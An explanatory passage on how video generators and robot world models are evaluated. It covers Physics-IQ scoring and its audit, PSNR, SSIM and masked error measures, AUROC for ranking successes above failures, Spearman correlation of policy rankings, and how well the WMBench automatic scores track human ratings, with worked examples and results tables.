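$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Physics-IQ compares a generated video with a real one using four measures. Three measure how much the motion overlaps, by dividing the area where both videos have motion by the area where at least one does. The first ignores when the motion happens, the second compares the videos frame by frame, and the third weights each place by how much motion it has. The fourth measure is mean squared error. Two takes of the same event overlapped by 0.68, 0.54 and 0.58 on the three motion measures, and Physics-IQ treats this level of agreement as a score of 100. In January 2025 the best of eight model versions scored 29.5.

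In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos. In 59 recordings, something unrelated to the event also moved. They corrected both problems and changed the scoring, because the original method divided scores by the agreement between takes, averaged across all events.

Suppose two takes of falling dominoes overlap by 0.9 and two takes of a breaking glass by 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Under the old rule, a generated glass as close to the first take as the second take was would get 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The new rule compares each video $n$ with the takes of its own event:

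$$s_n=\frac14\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_n^{k}}{r_n^{k}}\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the generated video's result when compared with the first take, $r$ is the second take's result when compared with the first, and $k$ indexes the three motion measures. The same glass example now gets the maximum score.

The table shows the average of four runs for each model in 2026, first with the original prompts, footage and scoring, and then with all three changes.

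| Model | Original | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The highest published score on the original test was 62.6 at the time of the audit, but it came from another system and isn't comparable with the scores in the verified column.

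Sora 2's results show that factors other than physics can greatly affect the score. Better prompts alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because they stopped unwanted camera movement. With the old prompts, it had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, so the service called Sora 2 had apparently changed by April 2026.

The models rank in nearly the same order across repeated runs, but Bansal and colleagues point out that it is unclear how well Physics-IQ agrees with human judgment. The second take shows only that a faithful repeat scores well. If the glass broke in both takes, a video in which it bounces and survives would still score badly, even if that outcome was equally possible.

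One of the filmed scenes is a rubber duck sitting still on a table. Wan 2.2, given the original prompt, added a hand that touched the duck. That is possible, but the recording has no such motion. The new prompts therefore tell the generator to show only the described setup and actions. Physics-IQ works best when the starting frame and prompt leave little doubt about what happens next. Its ceiling then allows for small differences in timing and position.

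### Attractive videos of impossible events

In one Physics-IQ scene, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In a video generated by Runway Gen 3, a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights the candle. Motamed and colleagues judged every frame to be high quality, although the sequence is impossible.

To compare realism with physics more generally, a further test measured realism by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the generated video from pairs of real and generated ones. It was right only 55.6% of the time for the original Sora, close to guessing, which made Sora the most realistic model by this measure. Sora also had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new shot. Across the eight model versions, the correlation between realism and physics was not statistically significant (r = -0.46). With so few models, only a correlation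 stronger than about 0.7 would be significant, so this result can't rule out a moderate relationship.

VideoPhy-2 compared people's physics ratings of individual videos with two automatic scores. The ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with a beauty score and 0.002 with a motion score based on optical flow. Videos with higher beauty scores were therefore hardly more likely to be rated as physically possible.

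PVBench's text-to-video results also separate visual quality from physics. In the table, visual quality covers consistency, smoothness and the look of the frames, and the physics column averages the four groups of physical measures.

| Model | Visual quality | Physics | Forces and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 68.4 | 46.3 | 30.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 68.1 | 35.2 | 20.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 63.4 | 36.8 | 24.8 |
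| SANA-Video 2.0 | 58.2 | 36.3 | 18.7 |
| LingBot-Video | 58.0 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55.4 | 40.1 | 25.3 |

Wan2.2 nearly matches Seedance on visual quality but has the lowest physics score of the six models. MiniMax H3 ranks last on visual quality but second on physics. Seedance leads on both, so developers don't have to choose between them.

### A hidden ball that has to come back

A video can also fail by leaving out the event that matters. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether generators keep track of objects that are out of sight and treat solid objects as solid. It uses 150 kinds of animated scene, with two questions from each. In one, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel, and the generator has to continue the video so that the same three balls come out in their own lanes.

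Each question has a target animation, so the researchers could calculate PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. They treat these metrics as secondary to human judgments because a model can score well on SSIM by reproducing the unchanging scene, even if the hidden object never reappears. The tunnel, floor and background fill most of the picture, and a missing ball affects only a small part of it.

For the main ranking, 20 people made 361 blind comparisons between 14 models, judging prompt adherence, natural motion and object permanence together.

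| Model | Human rating | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | 1,724 | 0.942 | 0.115 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,724 | 0.938 | 0.105 |
| PWM-WROP | 1,680 | 0.917 | 0.081 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,650 | 0.770 | 0.282 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,493 | 0.937 | 0.151 |
| Kling O3 Pro | 1,471 | 0.933 | 0.163 |

Gemini and Kling score close to the leaders on SSIM, while Seedance is far behind. But people rated Seedance well above Kling, and the confidence intervals for those two don't overlap. SSIM has some value here, since the two models people liked best also have the highest SSIM, but it would mislead someone choosing between Seedance and Kling.

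The comparison partly reflects how the models work. Gemini and Kling edit the input clip frame by frame, which makes it hard for them to show anything that happens afterwards. The researchers trained their own model, PWM-WROP, on 1.5 million examples from the same 150 kinds of scene.

Even the top-rated models made basic errors. When a ball rolled towards a barrier with a hole half the ball's width, Seedance, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0 Prime all showed it passing through. In a pool scene that should have had seven balls, Gemini generated twelve or more, and one then vanished on impact. A program could catch the errors in the pool scene by counting the balls, without predicting where each one should go.

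### Where the checks run out

Physics-IQ covers 66 events staged in front of fixed cameras. Adding another means setting it up, filming it twice and checking the footage for stray movement. Rules cover a much wider range of scenes because they need no footage, but they depend on judges noticing when a video breaks them.

Tracking works best for an object that keeps its shape. Rädsch and colleagues note that the trajectory tests in Morpheus don't naturally cover splashes, flowing liquids or spreading changes in a material. A dropped glass is also hard to track once it shatters, because the program no longer has one object to follow.

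Lost tracks can also distort the average. Morpheus scores only videos from which it can extract a valid path. If a ball dissolves in 40 of a generator's 100 videos and the tracker loses it each time, the average covers only the other 60 and may still look good. Evaluators should report how many videos they couldn't track and check whether the tracker or the generator caused the failures.

Some prompts ask for impossible events. If a user wants a glass that falls upwards, VideoPhy-2's raters would mark a correct video as a violation, because they judge the physics without seeing the prompt. Another benchmark, Impossible Videos, has 260 prompts that ask generators to break physical, biological or social laws. A trajectory test can't check magical events, because no equation describes them, but it can check unusual settings that obey physical laws. For a ball thrown on Mars, the test only needs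 a different value for gravity, whereas FVD would need footage that nobody has.

A video may break few physical rules because little happens in it. For example, a glass that stays on the table conserves energy and momentum. VideoPhy-2 keeps such videos from scoring well by also requiring them to follow the prompt, and PhyGround does so by stating an outcome that has to occur. In Physics-IQ, a frozen video of a moving event scores zero on three of the four measures because it has no motion to overlap with the motion in the recording.

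Because these checks judge one video at a time, a generator that always shows a dropped glass surviving could pass them all, even if nine out of ten real glasses break.

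## When is there enough of a right answer for a reference to help?

A recording of a falling glass shows its correct height in each frame, but only one of the many ways it could shatter. A reference video is a fair test only of what the input determines, and tasks differ in how much that is. For this reason, *Kepler4D* doesn't treat recorded footage as the test of an edited motion.

### How much the input determines

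A video decoder has to return the video that went in, so PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all measure something relevant. Modern video generators usually contain such a decoder as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses frames into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds them. *VideoCanvas* uses PSNR to test what the autoencoders of two generators, HunyuanVideo and CogVideo, can handle. The test needs no human raters because the correct output is the input. Blacking out roughly half of the pixels in single images lowered PSNR after rebuilding by only 0.89 and 1.13 dB, but blacking out most of the frames in a video lowered it by 6.12 and 7.01 dB, a four- to fivefold increase in squared error. *VideoCanvas* therefore encodes each supplied picture separately instead of surrounding it with black frames.

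Some tasks determine only part of the video. VideoCanvas lets a user place a picture, or a piece of one, at any position and moment, and the model fills in the rest. The researchers measure PSNR only in the regions the user supplied. If $p$ is the supplied picture and $m_i$ is 1 for supplied pixels and 0 for all others, the squared error becomes

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{supplied}}=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,(x_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i m_i}$$

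If a dog fills a fifth of one frame, a photograph of the dog is the reference for that fifth, and the comparison excludes the beach around it.

The researchers compared three ways of feeding pictures into the same generator. The table shows the results for whole pictures, including the choices of 25 viewers.

| Method | PSNR in supplied regions | Amount of motion | Viewers' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
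| Overwrite part of the compressed video | 26.72 | 24.2 | 7.3% |
| Add the picture as extra channels | 25.83 | 41.2 | 24.2% |
| VideoCanvas | 26.06 | 44.8 | 68.5% |

The overwriting method reproduced the supplied pictures most accurately, but its videos barely moved and viewers liked them least. PSNR correctly measured how closely each method reproduced the pictures, but a developer who used it as an overall score would have picked the worst of the three methods.

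PSNR can also check timing. The autoencoder packs four frames into one step, so a picture meant for frame 3 could end up a frame or two away. When the researchers plotted PSNR for each frame, it peaked at exactly the intended frame with their method, but the peak moved without their timing correction. Another variant, which took the picture's data from a compressed version of the whole source video, gave a nearly flat curve, a sign that the motion had collapsed.

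Most of a withheld camera view of a known scene has one right answer. Suppose five cameras film a dog at the same instant, and a model has to produce the fifth view from the other four. A tuft of fur that several of the four cameras can see has one correct position in the fifth view, so a pixel comparison is fair there. If none of the four can see the dog's far side, more than one set of markings is plausible, and an evaluator should score those pixels separately. PlayGen2, the Doom simulator, follows the same principle by using frame comparisons only when the model starts with the complete map.

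### A faster copy of a slow model

Developers often speed up a generator by reusing or skipping some calculations. The slow version's video is then a reference for every input, even an open prompt, because the aim is to get the same video sooner. Both versions should start from the same noise, since a different seed would change the video even without the speedup.

In *RoboWorM*, Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of speeding up three robot world models, with about 29,000 generated videos. They used PSNR to compare each video from a sped-up model with the one from the original model. Caching, which reuses earlier results, made the models 1.7 times as fast on average and 2.3 times at best, with little loss of quality. Dropping image patches made them only 1.2 times as fast and lost more quality.

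This comparison can't reveal faults in the slow model. If the slow model makes a robot's forearm stretch, a fast model that copies it perfectly will make the forearm stretch too. Le Thien and colleagues therefore add two checks that need no reference video.

The first, KIVA, uses a network trained on real robot footage to estimate the 3D positions of the robot's joints. It compares the distances between connected joints with the robot's known dimensions and, for single-arm robots, also checks for sudden jerks. A forearm's length doesn't change as the arm moves, so the length check has a right answer even when there is no single correct motion. KIVA's judgments matched human labels 73.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the best vision-language model.

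The other check, RIGIS, is for videos that show one scene from several cameras. It estimates the depth of each view, combines the views into a 3D scene and projects that scene back onto each camera. If the views show different scenes, the colours and depths won't match. It also checks that fixed cameras don't drift. Its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.75, compared with 0.33 for the best vision-language model. Neither check tests whether a gripper is really touching an object.

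### When the actions are known

A world model for a robot often receives the commands sent to the arm as well as the opening frame. The commands determine most of the arm's path, though not exactly how a towel crumples in its grip. RoboWorM includes DreamDojo, which receives actions, and DreamGen, which is built on the same kind of generator but receives a written instruction. On short single-camera tasks, DreamDojo's PSNR was 26.6 dB to DreamGen's 20.0 dB for single-arm robots, 21.4 to 18.7 dB for two-armed robots and 16.8 to 12.6 dB for humanoids. The models also differ in their training, so the actions may not account for the whole gap. A video closer to the reference also wasn't always sounder. On the humanoid tasks, KIVA flagged 13.0% of DreamDojo's segments and only 4.7% of DreamGen's.

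PSNR can also be high when the few pixels that decide whether a task succeeds are wrong. Suppose a robot has to lift a cup, in a video 256 pixels wide and high with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the recording, the gripper touches the cup. In the generated frame, a gap two pixels wide and 20 pixels high separates them, and only those 40 pixels are wrong, each by 0.5. The mean squared error is 40 × 0.25 / 65,536, or about 0.00015, which gives an excellent PSNR of 38 dB even though the gripper isn't holding the cup.

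The error grows only slightly when the arm rises. If the lift fails and a cup covering 300 pixels stays on the table, about 600 pixels are wrong and PSNR is 26.4 dB. A video that shows the lift correctly but is too bright by 0.05 everywhere scores lower, at 26.0 dB.

### Ranking successes above failures

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GroundedDream* that training on pixel error has the same weakness, because it gives little weight to the small area where a gripper meets an object. They trained a robot world model to match the features that V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video network, extracts from recorded runs, and kept an ordinary training objective for picture quality.

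To test the result, they took 500 action sequences from a simulator, of which 284 had succeeded at the task and 216 had failed. Each world model received the opening frame and the recorded actions and generated a 12-second video. A separate network then gave each video a score $s$ for how likely it was to show the finished task. A useful world model should make successful sequences look more successful than failed ones. The measure, called AUROC, is the share of success–failure pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half:

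$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{284\times216}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

There are 61,344 such pairs, and guessing would give 0.5. The table compares five of the versions tested. Its picture scores use the front camera. Ctrl-World is an earlier robot world model, and Self Forcing trains a model on its own output. "Aligned on compressed data" uses the GroundedDream method with an autoencoder's numbers instead of V-JEPA 2's features.

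| World model | PSNR | LPIPS | FVD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 20.44 | 0.134 | 82.4 | 0.610 |
| Starting model | 22.07 | 0.103 | 77.8 | 0.712 |
| Self Forcing | 22.23 | 0.098 | 58.9 | 0.702 |
| Aligned on compressed data | 22.99 | 0.107 | 195.5 | 0.793 |
| GroundedDream | 23.94 | 0.061 | 35.8 | 0.849 |

GroundedDream cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 28.8% to 15.1%. Self Forcing improved all three picture scores over the starting model but did not improve the ranking, though the 0.010 difference in AUROC could easily be chance.

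The results also support using a reference here. Across the 13 versions in the paper's main comparison and ablation tests, AUROC has a rank correlation of 0.94 with PSNR and 0.76 with lower FVD. Because the opening frame and every action are fixed, a video that drifts from the recording is probably wrong. Many of the 13 versions share a starting model, so these correlations may be weaker among unrelated ones.

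Some of the errors come from the scoring network. On 500 videos from the simulator itself, it classified 468 correctly, but it labeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes and only 8 of the 276 successes as failures. Even with a perfect world model, it would have estimated a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%.

### Testing a world model by what it is for

Developers usually want a robot world model so that they can run fewer trials on a real robot. One direct test is therefore to run several control policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions from its camera images, both in the world model and on a real robot. In the world model, each policy chooses an action from the opening frame, the model generates the next frames, and the policy chooses again from those until the task ends. The evaluator counts the successes and compares them with those in the real trials.

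Suppose a developer tests five policies.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 65% | 85% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 88% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 40% | 70% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 20% | 60% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings. With $n$ policies, no ties, and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of policy $i$, it is

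$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Only B and C have swapped places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The world model is good at choosing between these policies, but its predictions are too high by 27.6 percentage points on average, so it would be a poor guide to whether policy E is ready for use.

An evaluator can also check whether the predicted successes are the real ones:

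$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{correctly predicted successes}+\text{correctly predicted failures}}{\text{number of trials}}$$

Suppose 50 of 100 real trials succeed and the world model also predicts 50 successes, but only 30 of them are the same trials. The predicted success rate is exactly right, but the model gets only 30 successes and 30 failures right, so agreement is 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing outcomes trial by trial works best when the real robot and the world model receive the same actions. If the policy reacts to generated frames, a small error in them can lead it to choose different actions, and the two runs are no longer the same trial.

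Liu and colleagues compared success rates for saved versions of two robot policies, π0 and π0.5. The "real" results in this test came from a simulator. The Spearman correlations were as follows.

| World model | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| GroundedDream | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Each correlation pools several tasks. If every policy does well on an easy task and badly on a hard one, a world model can get a high correlation by giving lower scores on the hard task, even if it can't rank the policies on either. A developer choosing between policies for one task needs the correlation for that task alone.

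The most demanding test is to train a policy inside the world model and then run it on a real robot. Liu and colleagues did this for four tasks, including stacking cups and inserting a test tube, testing each policy in 200 real trials. The initial policy succeeded in 31% of trials. Further training inside the starting world model raised this to 39%, and training inside GroundedDream raised it to 51%.

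### GigaWorld-1 and the scores that track outcomes

A much larger study, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), built the benchmark WMBench from 2,989 recorded runs on real robots, covering eight kinds of task. People steered the robot in about half the runs, and control policies, which sometimes failed, steered it in the rest. The world models started from the opening frame of runs they hadn't seen in training, and a policy then interacted with the generated video until the task ended.

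The study used 324,000 video segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. A complete run has 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs. Three people compared each run with its real counterpart and rated it from 0 to 3. These ratings give the benchmark's main score, WMES.

| Score | Outcome | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as the real run | Accurate motion, no obvious distortion |
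| 2 | Same as the real run | Distorted objects, faulty physics or misaligned motion |
| 1 | Different | Stable, with the arm mostly following its commands |
| 0 | Different | Severely distorted or nonsensical |

In WMES, a correct outcome is worth two points and a good video is worth one. A model with 60% of outcomes right and consistently good videos averages 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2. A model with 80% of outcomes right but consistently poor videos averages 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The first model would rank higher, though the second is better at predicting whether a policy succeeds.

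Ma and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and WMES across the competition entries.

| Automatic score | Correlation with WMES |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.88 |
| Perspective and depth, judged by a vision-language model | 0.86 |
| Following the instruction, judged by the same kind of model | 0.84 |
| Similarity between descriptions of the real and generated videos | 0.11 |
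| Robot–object interaction, judged by a vision-language model | -0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | -0.42 |
| Background consistency | -0.45 |

The top scores are useful for finding models with a high WMES, but they agree with WMES partly because WMES is itself higher for good-looking videos. We therefore can't tell from these data how well subject consistency would predict outcomes separately from appearance.

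Entries with higher background and photometric consistency tended to have lower WMES. Photometric consistency measures whether surfaces keep the same texture as they move. Ma and colleagues trace both negative correlations to a baseline that outputs a completely still video. Its surfaces and background never change, but the video doesn't reflect the robot's actions. It also never shows a completed task, so the baseline predicts failure for every policy and can't be used to rank them.

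This explanation doesn't fully fit the benchmark's design. The paper describes a penalty for nearly static video in both scores, but subject consistency has the same penalty and the highest correlation of all. The penalty may have been too weak in the two scores with lower correlations. Good videos could also score lower because a correctly moving arm covers and uncovers the background.

The study also uses PSNR to measure how quickly a model drifts from the recording. In the first eight seconds, the generators SVD, Wan 2.2 and Wan 2.1 all scored between 14.1 and 14.5 dB. Between 32 and 40 seconds, SVD scored 6.9 dB, Wan 2.2 scored 10.1 dB and Wan 2.1 scored 13.4 dB. Adding a memory of earlier frames to Wan 2.1 raised its score in this later period to 17.4 dB. Most of these differences would not have appeared in a test on short clips.

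These findings guided the design of the paper's own world model, GigaWorld-1. Its headline improvement of 14.9% over Wan 2.2 is in the average of six automatic scores, which rose from 0.595 to 0.683, and not in WMES. One of the six, the similarity between descriptions, had a correlation of only 0.11 with WMES. A comparison with real robots on four tasks is more direct evidence. GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real rates than those of three competition models, two of which tended to predict too many successes.

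### Where tests by use fall short

A good result applies mainly to the tasks and policies in the test. Liu and colleagues trained a separate world model for each set of simulated tasks and each kind of policy, using runs by that policy. When they moved a bowl to positions outside the range in the training data, the policy's actual success rate on one task dropped from 68% to 0%. The starting model predicted a drop from 60% to 36%, and GroundedDream predicted a drop from 64% to 4%. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, but anyone relying on the starting model would have badly overestimated the policy's success at the new positions. A policy that improves during training can also reach situations that are new to both it and the world model.

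Checking the world model's ranking requires real trials, which take a lot of human time. Ma and colleagues cite the evaluation of the robot policy OpenVLA, which took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or 2.4 minutes each. The ranking from real trials can also be wrong. If one policy truly succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, the worse one will come out ahead about 13% of the time when each gets 50 trials. Detecting the difference in four tests out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 390 trials of each policy, or nearly 16 hours per policy.

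A useful simulator may also look poor. In the GroundedDream comparison, the version aligned on compressed data had an FVD of 195.5, two and a half times that of the starting model, and a slightly worse LPIPS. But it was better at ranking successes above failures and placed objects more accurately. A developer who first filtered world models by FVD would have discarded this one before testing either ability.

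### Measures for each task

The table matches common tasks to suitable measures and gives a fault that each choice can miss.

| Task | Suitable measures | Fault that can go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing and rebuilding a video | PSNR and SSIM, or LPIPS and DISTS if the decoder invents detail | Flicker between frames |
| Restoring a damaged video | LPIPS or DISTS, with a separate score for realism | Convincing detail that is false, such as a wrong number plate |
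| Keeping a supplied picture or an unedited background | PSNR in the supplied region only | A frozen or implausible video elsewhere |
| Producing a withheld camera view | PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on surfaces visible in the input | Errors on surfaces that no input camera shows |
| Speeding up a model | PSNR against the slow version, from the same input and noise | Faults that the slow version already has |
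| Continuing a video with several possible futures | Best-of-N PSNR with FVD | How often a single attempt is wrong |
| Predicting the result of known robot actions | PSNR over time, with AUROC for successes and failures | A missed grasp in an individual video |
| Comparing robot policies | Spearman's correlation and the gap in success rates | Errors in situations that the tested policies never reach |
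| Generating video from an open prompt | Human votes, separate quality scores and physical checks | Lost variety and small physical errors |
| Matching the variety of real footage | A distribution distance, with repeated samples from each prompt | Which individual videos are bad |
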